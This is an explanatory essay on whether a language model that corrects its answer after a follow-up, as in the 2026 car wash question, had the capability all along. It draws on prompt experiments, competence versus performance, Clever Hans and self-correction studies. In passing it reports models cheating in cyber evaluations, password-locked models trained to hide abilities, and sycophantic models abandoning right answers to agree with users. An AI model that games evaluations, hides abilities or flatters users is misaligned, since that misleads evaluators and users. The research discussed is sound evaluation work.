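# Does a model's correction after a follow-up prompt show that it had the capability all along?

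## A wrong answer, a follow-up and a right answer: the car wash example

In February 2026 a question for AI chatbots went viral: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Many chatbots recommended walking. When a researcher followed up by asking one of the underlying models how the car would get washed if the user walked, it nearly always switched to driving.

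Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. People disagree about what it shows when a model corrects its answer after a follow-up. Some conclude that the model had the capability from the start and that the first wording failed to bring it out. Others attribute the right answer to the user's second message. A third group uses the word "capability" only for success that a user can depend on, so for them one right answer after one failure shows little about whether the model has it.

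The car wash question is a convenient case because it is easy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that it requires no specialist knowledge, and that the short distance is a conspicuous cue in favor of walking, while an unstated requirement rules walking out. They trace the question to a post whose author had tried four chat assistants, all of which recommended walking, and they cite a later test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

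That test came from Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many vendors' models. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich had each model choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 of the 53 correctly chose driving. Over ten further tries, five models were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 were right some of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero out of ten. In one reply it noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the wash anyway, but it still chose walking. Opper also gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose driving, so many humans get the question wrong too.

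The original wording is now much less useful for testing current models. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that models have now learned the example from the web. Horrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, still counted 34 wrong answers in 89 runs of a near-identical question between March and May 2026. Opper asked four newer models once each in *I need to wash my car*. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered "drive", and Grok 4.3 answered "walk".

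Models still often failed new questions of this type in mid-2026. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 everyday requests that rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that invite calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. Wu and colleagues selected requests that could make a strong model fail, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models fail this way in ordinary use.

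### How a model arrives at an answer

A prompt is the text a model receives. Developers often put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. The context is all the text the model can draw on at a given moment, including its own earlier replies. When a model answers a follow-up (a later user message that invites it to reconsider), its context contains the original question, its first answer and the follow-up.

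A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. At temperature *T*, the software picks a token with score *z* with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). When *T* is near zero, it almost always picks the top-scoring token. At higher temperatures it picks other tokens more often, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different tries. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose driving in four of Wunderlich's ten runs and walking in the other six, with nothing changed between runs.

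A model generates each token based on all the tokens before it, so writing out intermediate steps can affect its conclusion. Users can ask for such step-by-step reasoning, and many products have a "thinking" mode that produces it automatically. Horrocks found that in the ChatGPT app, GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 all failed the car wash question with thinking off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. More reasoning can also lead a model away from the correct answer, as when DeepSeek R1 reached "drive" in April 2026, then began to treat the question as a riddle and answered "walk".

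A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also changes the weights, but a conversation does not. Danilevsky explains in the IBM article that a user who corrects a chatbot has not retrained it, because that takes a separate training cycle. The model therefore had the same weights when it gave the wrong first answer and the right second one. The second answer must have been better because of the added context, including any reasoning the model wrote along the way, or because of chance.

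### Jo's experiment

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, gives the fullest record of both answers to the car wash question in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, had answered "drive" when every other chatbot Jo tried answered "walk". Jo wanted to know which of the several layers in InterviewMate's system prompt was responsible for the different answer.

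Jo put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a temperature of 0.7, with the distance changed to 100 meters to match an existing benchmark. There were six versions of the system prompt and 20 separate runs of each. One version was empty. The others combined up to four layers:

- a role, which told the model that it was an expert adviser;
- a reasoning framework called STAR, which told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order;
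- facts about the user, here a woman named Sarah who is at home with her 2022 Honda Civic parked in the driveway;
- simulated notes from a document search, which added that the car needed a wash after a road trip.

A script sorted the replies by searching for phrases that recommend driving or walking. Whenever the first answer was wrong or ambiguous, Jo followed up by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The correction rate, which Jo calls the recovery rate, is the share of wrong first answers that become right after the follow-up. The counts in the last column below are calculated from Jo's percentages.

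| System prompt | Right first answers | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 of 20 | 95% (19 of 20) |
| Role | 0 of 20 | 100% (20 of 20) |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 67% (2 of 3) |
| Role and user facts | 6 of 20 | 100% (14 of 14) |
| Role, STAR and user facts | 19 of 20 | 0% (0 of 1) |
| Role, STAR, user facts and notes | 20 of 20 | nothing to correct |

Across all six versions, the follow-up led to a correct answer in 55 of the 58 cases where the first answer was wrong. With an empty system prompt, the model never answered "drive" at first, but it did so 19 times out of 20 after the user added one more line.

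Jo's own interest was in the first answers. The framework alone produced 17 correct first answers, against 6 for the user facts alone, a gap that chance would produce about once in a thousand experiments. Jo attributes the gap to the "task" line. In all 17 successes the model had written a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, and in all three failures it had written one about the person. "STAR does not give the model new information," Jo writes. Jo's explanation is that the framework makes the model write down its goal before it reaches a conclusion, and the conclusion then follows from what it wrote.

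Jo also notes the apparent paradox that the prompts with the best first answers had the worst correction rates. Jo suggests that a model which has argued for walking in four orderly steps has more text in its context pulling it toward the same answer again. That may be right, but the 67% rests on three failures and the 0% on one. One different reply would have changed the 67% to 33% or 100%. The high rates are much more reliable because they rest on 14 to 20 failures each.

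These results are firm only for this follow-up. Jo lists its leading wording as a limitation of the study and says that a neutral "Are you sure?" would have been a better test of self-correction. Jo also sent the follow-up only to runs that had gone wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how it would affect a right answer.

A second study, dated eleven days after the first, complicated the result for STAR. In Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the short prompt with role and framework scored 100 out of 100 on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside InterviewMate's working system prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines, the same framework scored 0 of 20 with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to state its conclusion first. (Jo also withdrew the suggestion that the first study had explained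 InterviewMate's original "drive", and now thinks that a quirk of the user profile probably produced it.)

One reply in that second study opened with "Short answer: Walk.", went through the four steps, noted that the car has to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive. Jo describes the steps after "Walk" as rationalization of an answer the model had already committed to. But this reply ended up recommending the opposite, so it looks more like a correction, made without a follow-up from the user.

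### Kinds of follow-up

"The model corrected itself when asked again" can describe very different exchanges. The table sorts follow-ups by how much information they add to the context and gives an example of each for the car wash question.

| Kind | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Request to think again | "Please go through it once more, step by step." | Room for more written reasoning, and perhaps a suggestion of doubt |
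| Bare challenge | "Are you sure?" | A sign that the user doubts the answer, with no reason and no alternative |
| Hint | "Check that your plan is feasible." | A place to look, without naming the problem |
| Leading follow-up | "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" | The problem itself, or something close to it |
| Asserted alternative | "I think I should drive." | A complete answer, which may be right or wrong |

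These kinds of follow-up overlap. A specific enough hint is a leading follow-up, and so is an asserted alternative that happens to be correct. Even a bare challenge gives the model some information. *The Carwash Test*, the methodology page for Horrocks's runs, rules out all second turns for this reason. After "are you sure?", the model can work from its own answer and the user's reaction, and Horrocks regards that as a different test.

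How much a prompt reveals can change the result. Wu and colleagues took replies in which a model had noticed the impossibility but gone along with the request anyway, and retested those items with three prompts. One gave a soft hint about feasibility, one stated the trap outright, and one dropped the original task and asked only for the relevant piece of common knowledge. The outright statement and the common-knowledge question each turned more than 90% of the failures into clean passes in all four models tested, while the soft hint did so in only two. Because the models had already shown some awareness of the problem in these replies, the rates are probably higher than they would be for a model that had missed it entirely.

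### The inference in four steps

The argument from a correction to a capability that was there all along is seldom written out in full. Wunderlich comes close in discussing GLM-4.7, a model that failed the single run and then passed six of ten: "the capability is clearly in the weights." There it was repetition that revealed the success. Applied to a follow-up, the argument runs:

1. The first answer was wrong.
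2. The follow-up added nothing that the model lacked.
3. The second answer was right.
4. So the model already had the capability when it gave the first answer.

Few people would contest premise 1 for the car wash, though the IBM article mentions defenders of the chatbots who call the question unclear. A more serious difficulty is that a model can answer the same question differently each time, and the first answer is only one of those possible answers. GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single run and would more likely than not have been right on the next. If asking again in a new conversation, or allowing more room to think, works as well as the follow-up, then the wrong answer was not representative of the model's behavior, and there is no reason to credit the correction to the follow-up in particular. That would weaken the claim that the follow-up brought out the capability, but the conclusion that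 the model had it all along would still stand and might be better supported.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 2, and it depends on what counts as adding something. Jo's follow-up contains no fact about cars or car washes that was missing from the question. In the runs with user facts, the model was even given the car's location, and it failed 14 times and recovered 14 times. A defender of the inference can fairly say that the model already had all the information it needed. A critic will answer that the whole difficulty of the puzzle is noticing that you can't get the car washed if you walk there, and that the user did this hard part by mentioning both in one sentence.

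Premise 3 is true as far as the wording of the second answer goes, but the question offers only two options. A model that abandons "walk" under any sort of pressure will say "drive" and appear to have understood. Giving the model the same follow-up after a right first answer would test whether this is what happened. A general lean toward driving would also produce the correct word, so Li and colleagues pair each such question with a nearly identical one without the requirement.

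Premises 1 to 3 can all be true without 4 being true. From the outside, a model that had the knowledge but didn't use it can look much like one that lacked the knowledge and worked it out from the user's cue. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two cases by examining a model's internal states and by checking whether a small amount of fine-tuning makes it succeed consistently. Whether 4 follows also depends on what "capability" means. Someone who uses it to mean success across equivalent wordings and repeated attempts can accept premises 1 to 3 and still reject 4, because a model that needed a follow-up to correct its first answer has not yet shown that kind of success.

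## The view that the capability was present and the first prompt failed to draw it out

People who say that a model "had it all along" assume that a capability can exist without being shown. Linguists and psychologists call what a system can do its competence and what it does on one occasion its performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. On this view, the wrong first answer was a failure of performance, and the follow-up prompt worked by removing an obstacle.

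### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows how to conjugate "swim" but made a slip. The same speaker may fail to follow a sentence with several nested clauses because working memory is limited. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

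Firestone, a psychologist, gives a more striking example from research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But they also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists tested them with a puppet show in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. Firestone writes that they "knew about gravity all along", which is just what people say of a model after a correction. The conclusion is convincing because the unsupported objects in the show floated, so the show could hardly have taught the infants that such objects fall.

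The same reasoning can count against a capability. Chimpanzees that grow up around people never learn to speak, but their vocal tract might be what prevents it, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence. Anyone who blames a model's failure on an obstacle should likewise name the obstacle and predict that the model will succeed without it, accepting that another failure would count against the capability.

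### Why a failure is weak evidence

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define performance and competence without referring to what a model "knows". Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's "computational capacity to meet that normative standard under ideal conditions".

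Test performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats can succeed without competence, and a well-prepared student can fail because of exam nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models guard against overestimating a model's competence but neglect the ways a test can underestimate it. They call this neglect "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. They describe three kinds of factor that can hide an ability.

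A test may require more than the ability it is meant to measure. One group of researchers found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. Another researcher, Lampinen, noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. The models did as well as the people or better when the prompt included a few worked examples.

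Too little computation can also hide an ability. The experimental model Huginn-0125 refines its internal state in a loop before it writes anything. One test sentence was about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few loops the model favored "jars" for the blank, and after more loops it favored "glow sticks", the correct answer. The prompt did not change, so this is a clear case of a model reaching the right answer without outside help.

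The third factor is interference between mechanisms. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and examined their internal workings. A network could already have learned a general method for adding and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorized earlier interfered until later training removed them. Here the claim of hidden competence is based on the network's mechanism as well as its behavior.

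Interference is a natural explanation for the car wash failures, since the mention of a short distance may keep the model from applying its knowledge that the car has to come along. Whether that counts as hidden competence depends on which ability the question tests, because Millière and Rathkopf require a masking factor to be conceptually independent of that ability. If the ability is knowing what a car wash needs, the distance is a distraction and the model may well be competent. If the ability is noticing an unstated requirement despite a distraction, then being misled by the distance is what lacking that ability looks like.

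Chomsky's distinction can also lead to a stricter standard. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, count a model as competent at a type of problem only if it answers correctly across the whole family, at every size and in every equivalent wording. In their problems, the model is given a list of who stands in front of whom and then answers a question about two of the people. With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original prompts correctly, but it answered both of two equivalent wordings correctly in only 56.8% of pairs. When Jiang and Zhai let GPT-5.4 reason a little before answering, instead of not at all, its accuracy on the original prompts rose from 77.1% to 97.7%. Millière and Rathkopf would presumably say that the reasoning lifted a computational limit on an ability the model already had. For Jiang and Zhai, it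 extends the range over which the model does well but doesn't establish competence across the family.

A single failure isn't decisive on either reading. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that successes and failures alike are "defeasible evidence", meaning evidence that further facts can overturn. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) likewise teach in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, that the result of one test can't prove that a capacity is present or absent. This removes the objection that a model which got the question wrong must have been unable to answer it, but it doesn't show that any particular model was able to.

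### The existence argument

A more direct argument for the view is based on the fact that a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. If *w* is the weights, *q* the question, *a* the first answer and *f* the follow-up, the probability that the model answers "drive" is P(drive | *q*; *w*) on the first turn and P(drive | *q*, *a*, *f*; *w*) on the second. The model produced *a* using only *q*, *w* and some random draws, so *f* is the only new outside input. If *f* carries little information about the right answer, most of what made the second answer right must have come from the weights applied to the original question.

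In simple cases, we can estimate how much information a follow-up prompt provides. If a user types "Are you sure?" whatever the question was, the phrase can't contain the answer to any particular question. But if the user types it only after wrong answers, a model can infer from it that the first answer was wrong. Among *k* equally likely options, picking the right one takes log₂ *k* bits of information, and ruling one out provides log₂(*k*/(*k* − 1)) bits.

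| Options | Bits needed | Bits supplied by "that was wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The existence argument is therefore strong when a model correctly answers an open-ended question after a bare challenge. It has almost no force for a two-option question like "walk or drive", because the model can correct a wrong answer just by switching to the other option.

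The premise about the weights is true, but on its own it supports neither side. In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir started from much the same fact and reached the opposite conclusion, writing that when models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy (2023) reconstruct the reasoning in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. The weights and the context fix the probabilities of the next word, and the model always computes them, so a failure can't be explained as a lapse. Katzir added that more time and resources would not help a model, which the gains from extra reasoning have since refuted. But the rest of the point stands, because the weights credited with "drive" also produced "walk", from a question that contained everything needed to answer it.

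Giving the weights "credit" is also ambiguous. They were the same both times, so they can't explain why the second answer differed from the first, but they may still explain where the content of the right answer came from. The claim that the follow-up made the difference and the claim that the knowledge was already there can therefore both be right.

A bigger problem is that "in the weights" is too broad a description. If a user writes out the answer and asks the model to repeat it, the model can reply correctly with unchanged weights, but it needs only the ability to copy. If a user explains a newly invented rule and the model applies it, the model already had the skill of following explanations, but the rule came from the user. Hu and Levy note that examples in a prompt give a model an opportunity for in-context learning, which means learning from the text in front of it. Lampinen's worked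 examples may have helped in that way, although Millière and Rathkopf treat them as removing a handicap. Their definition can't settle the matter until someone says which conditions count as ideal. Pen and paper seem fair for a student doing sums, but it is less clear whether a model should get a program that counts for it. Defenders of one model's skill at analogies asked for such a program after the model failed puzzles with a scrambled alphabet.

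A model can also get the second answer right without any competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that looks up memorized sums in a giant table. It would answer those sums correctly but still be unable to add, because it could not work out a new one. Cheating is also a practical worry. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. In a conversation, a user's hint can similarly give away the answer. A correction therefore supports the view only if the follow-up was uninformative and the model also succeeds on questions where switching its answer, copying or recall would not be enough.

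### Looking for knowledge in the probabilities

A model may have knowledge that its answers don't show. Since at least 2016, researchers have tested models' knowledge of grammar by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, instead of asking it which is better English. A model that gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" has picked up the rule, whatever it replies when asked.

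In 2023, Hu and Levy compared this direct method with three styles of prompt on three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, all old and weak by today's standards. The tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible ending (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), judging sentences one at a time, and choosing between two sentences. The direct method did best with few exceptions, one being that the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted words better when instructed to. Results from the direct method and from prompts also agreed less as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction.

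Hu and Levy suggested that if models have competence at all, it is natural to look for it in these probabilities and to treat prompted answers as performance. They concluded that failing a prompt that asks for a judgment about language does not conclusively show that a model lacks the rule. Millière and Rathkopf use this comparison between probabilities and prompted answers as their main example of an extra task demand, though they credit it to a later paper by Hu and Frank.

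Researchers still use this idea. Van Duijn and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kouwenhoven and others on false-belief tests, in which a model must predict where a character will look for something that was moved while the character was away. A base model, which hasn't had the training that turns it into an assistant, may give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one even if it can't reply in the required format. But companies often withhold access to the probabilities this method requires. OpenAI removed much of that access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

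This method is hard to apply to the car wash question because a model's "walk" is already a sample from its probabilities. A model that says "walk" 20 times out of 20 almost certainly gives "drive" a low probability in that context. A researcher could instead compare the probabilities of two statements, one saying that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed and one saying that it can stay at home. If the model preferred the first, that would show it has the fact. Wu and colleagues showed much the same thing by prompting models with common-knowledge questions. Neither result would show that the model can apply the fact to a question that doesn't mention it, which is the ability in dispute.

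### Why safety evaluators lean this way

People who test models for dangerous abilities have a practical reason to distrust failures. If testers report that a model can't plan a cyberattack because it failed under one prompt, an attacker with a better prompt may prove them wrong. Elicitation methods try to draw out the best a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists careful prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several replies, and having several copies of a model criticize one another. According to the paper, the gains can match those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

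The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a simple test and what it can do with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) traces the idea to AISI, Apollo Research and METR, which all evaluate models. Apollo observed in 2024 that models which fail without tools or examples often succeed under better conditions. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found that elicitation made a much larger difference than the model version on some tasks. They conclude that a claim about what a model can do describes only a test setup if it omits the elicitation method.

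AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in one set of cyber tests only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI concludes, much as Millière and Rathkopf do, that a model may fail at a task it could have done because the testers stopped it too early. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

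More computation doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI study behind several of these results, that when a model stops improving, it may have reached a real limit, or the test may have failed to bring out what it can do. Nim's teachers had the same difficulty because they could never be sure they had tried everything.

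Evaluations can also err in the other direction, by overstating how useful a model is. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

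The evaluators' caution is reasonable, but it supports "all along" less than it may seem to. AISI describes elicitation experiments as designed to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve does not need to distinguish unlocking from enhancing, because an ability that a prompt creates is as dangerous as one that it reveals. But the distinction is essential for deciding whether a correction shows that the model already had the capability when it first answered.

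### What the view predicts

If the follow-up only removes an obstacle, its content should matter little, so "Are you sure?" or a request to think again should correct nearly as many errors as a question that names the problem. Jo's experiment can't test this because its only follow-up was a leading one. Self-Correction Bench comes closer to testing it, by checking whether the word "Wait" gets models to fix errors they had left uncorrected.

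McFadyen and colleagues also tried something like an empty follow-up. In one condition, the model read only "Your answer has been saved" after each submission, along with an invitation to refine the answer or try a different approach. In the other, it was also told whether its answer was right. Across six models, repeated submissions improved results on all five benchmarks, as this view would lead us to expect. But being told whether the answer was right made the most difference on two benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models had to answer without tools. On that exam, the information in the follow-up seems to explain some of the improvement, although part of the advantage of feedback may come from a rule that ended those runs at the first fully correct answer. Both conditions also gave the models extra attempts and far more computation, so the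 gains can't be attributed to the invitation alone.

If the follow-up draws out a capability the model already had, a model that changes "walk" to "drive" when challenged should also keep "drive" when that was its first answer. The cave rate, the share of right first answers that become wrong after the follow-up, should therefore be low. A defender of this view could attribute a high cave rate to another obstacle, such as a trained habit of deferring to users, but that habit could also explain the correction.

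The view also implies that a little training should make the model succeed reliably. If the model already has a working method and only fails to use it, a few examples should teach it when to do so, whereas a new skill should take many more. Researchers have tried this on password-locked models, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the car wash errors persisted after modest training on similar questions, the cause would start to look like a missing ability, as it did with Nim.

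## The view that the follow-up did the work

Skeptics about corrections think a model that gets the answer right after a follow-up may be in much the same position as Clever Hans, a horse that many people in Berlin in 1904 credited with abilities he lacked. Nim's teachers could never be sure they hadn't made the opposite mistake and overlooked an ability. Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, and tapped out answers to questions about sums, dates and music with his hoof. He was usually right, and a commission of 13 people found no trickery.

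### Clever Hans and the questioner's cue

Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who worked out what Hans was doing, reports in *Clever Hans* (1911) that the horse answered 90 to 100% of questions correctly when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner didn't. In one series of tests with large blinders, Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't.

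After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but didn't move until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

Hans even seemed to correct himself when he was about to make a mistake. If the questioner's head moved a moment late, Hans pulled his hoof back just before it touched the ground.

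In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the computer scientist Kambhampati (2024) warns of the same effect when a person keeps prompting a model until it produces a correct plan. The model may only be guessing while the person, who knows which answers are right, unintentionally steers it. Kambhampati therefore asks whether a prompt adds knowledge about the problem or merely urges the model to try again. Kambhampati also claims that language models don't reason at all and only retrieve approximate memories. That claim has held up poorly, but the warning about steering doesn't depend on it.

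The comparison holds in one important respect, because in both cases someone who knows the answer decides when the exchange ends. A user who knows that the car has to be at the car wash asks again after "walk" and stops after "drive", much as von Osten stopped Hans at the right number. Jo built this rule into the experiment by sending the follow-up only after wrong or ambiguous first answers.

The comparison fails in other respects. Hans did no better than chance without the signal, whereas some models choose driving on their first try without any steering. The signal gave Hans the whole answer, and he would start tapping when someone leaned forward, even if nobody had asked him a question. But a model that reads "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" has to process a sentence that doesn't contain the word "drive". The suspicion is also much easier to test on a model. Pfungst needed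 stopwatches to establish that the head movement came before the horse's reaction, while anyone can read a follow-up in a transcript and resend it in different circumstances.

### Four ways to a right answer

The reasoning in question here is noticing, without help, that the car has to come along. A follow-up can lead a model to "drive" without that reasoning in at least four ways:

- It can state or imply the fact that the model failed to take into account.
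- It can signal that the first answer was wrong, so that the model picks another.
- It can invite the model to agree with the user.
- It can replace the original wording with one that happens to trigger a better-learned pattern.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that stating the answer corrected far more errors than asking again. The small model Qwen2.5-7B got 81 trivia questions wrong and stayed wrong when asked once more. Asking it several more times corrected two of the errors, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Giving it the right answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the phrasing. But Tran chose these questions because asking again had already failed, and the model may not have known the answers. Reasoning errors may be easier to correct.

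A follow-up can also supply a missing instruction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reexamined a task that required a model to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. An earlier study had reported that self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt hadn't clearly said that the text must include all of them, and the later prompts asked the model to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% on its first attempt. Adding the self-correction steps lowered the figure to 75.1%.

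Models tend to adopt views that users express, so a correction may simply be agreement. Tran cites earlier work that traces this tendency partly to human ratings that reward agreement, and other work in which models endorsed plainly false arithmetic. A model that answers "drive" after "I think I should drive" might have accepted "I think I should walk" just as readily. In Tran's own dialogues, models changed many right answers to wrong ones after the user suggested a plausible wrong answer. Jo's question is less direct, but it still suggests that the user sees a problem with walking.

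The effect of wording is the hardest of the four to separate from the view that a follow-up draws out an existing ability. Kambhampati describes planning tests in which his group disguised the names of actions and objects but left the problems otherwise unchanged. GPT-4's performance fell steeply, while conventional planning programs had no trouble, so GPT-4's success had depended on familiar words. A follow-up could help for the same reason, if a question about getting a car washed resembles text in which people drive to car washes, while a question about 50 meters resembles text in which people walk. A defender of latent capability would say the better wording elicited an ability the model already had. A skeptic would answer that a learned association between car washes and driving is not the same as working out what a trip requires, and that it would fail on an unfamiliar errand.

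### What switching alone can achieve

Suppose a question has *k* options, one of them right, and a model knows nothing about the subject. Whenever a user challenges its answer, it picks at random from the other options. If the first answer was wrong, the right one is among the remaining *k* − 1, so the model's correction rate is 1/(*k* − 1).

| Options | Correction rate from random switching | Weight of one correction |
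|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 33% | 3 |
| 5 | 25% | 4 |
| 100 | 1% | 99 |

The last column compares the hypothesis that the model understands the question and always corrects its errors with the hypothesis that it switches answers at random. Each correction multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by the number shown. If a model corrects its answers to ten different four-option questions, the odds increase by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. With two options the factor is 1, so corrections don't change the odds, however many there are.

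The car wash question has only two options, so a model that always switched its answer when challenged would have changed to "drive" in all 58 cases. Jo's follow-up led to "drive" in 55 of them. A model that switched 95% of the time, without understanding why the car matters, would produce about the same result. Repeating the experiment would measure the rate more precisely but wouldn't help explain it.

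This does not mean that Claude was switching blindly. The full replies could be better evidence than the one-word answer, because a model that explains why the car has to be there has done more than switch. But it could build that explanation from the user's question. The more direct check is to send the same follow-up after a correct first answer. A model that always switches would abandon every correct answer, giving it a cave rate of 100%.

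### Self-correction with and without an answer key

In 2023, several studies reported that models could improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. Huang and colleagues noticed that the experimenters in some of these studies had used an answer key to decide when to stop. They asked the model to review an answer again only if it was wrong, so the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

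Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again based on its review, for up to two rounds. The questions came from a set of grade-school math problems, a five-option test of common sense, and a set that requires combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After review, with answer key | After two rounds, without key |
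|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, combined facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, combined facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. On the math problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

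The first version of the paper also contains a chance baseline for the common-sense test. Huang and colleagues kept the answer key but replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options not yet tried. On average, the first round of guessing corrects a quarter of the errors and the second corrects a third of the rest, for a total of half. Guessing would therefore have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as high as the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. GPT-4 reached 85.5% by reviewing its answers, while guessing would have raised its score to 91.0%. In its sample of 200 questions, it corrected 7 of its 36 errors, and guessing would have corrected 18 on average. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, which could keep its answer while the guesser had to change. But the baseline shows that a large gain after a follow-up needn't involve any understanding.

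Some corrections do look like real reasoning. In one math problem, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18. Asked to review its answer and find problems, it identified the mistake and answered $24. The instruction didn't say where the mistake was, and a math problem has too many possible answers for elimination to help. Defenders of the "all along" view have this sort of case in mind, but the models also reported mistakes in answers that were right, which is a difficulty for that view.

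The evidence that reviewing doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. An instruction to find problems implies that there are some. When GPT-4-Turbo was given a more neutral request to verify the answer and explain, its score on each of two tests fell by only half a percentage point, or one question out of 200, after two rounds.

### Does the content of the criticism matter?

Two other studies from October 2023 varied what GPT-4 was told about its errors. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave it 100 graph-coloring problems, which require coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. It solved 16% on the first try. With a reliable program checking its answers and up to 15 further tries, it solved nearly 40%. The rate was about the same whether the program listed every error or only reported that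 the answer was wrong.

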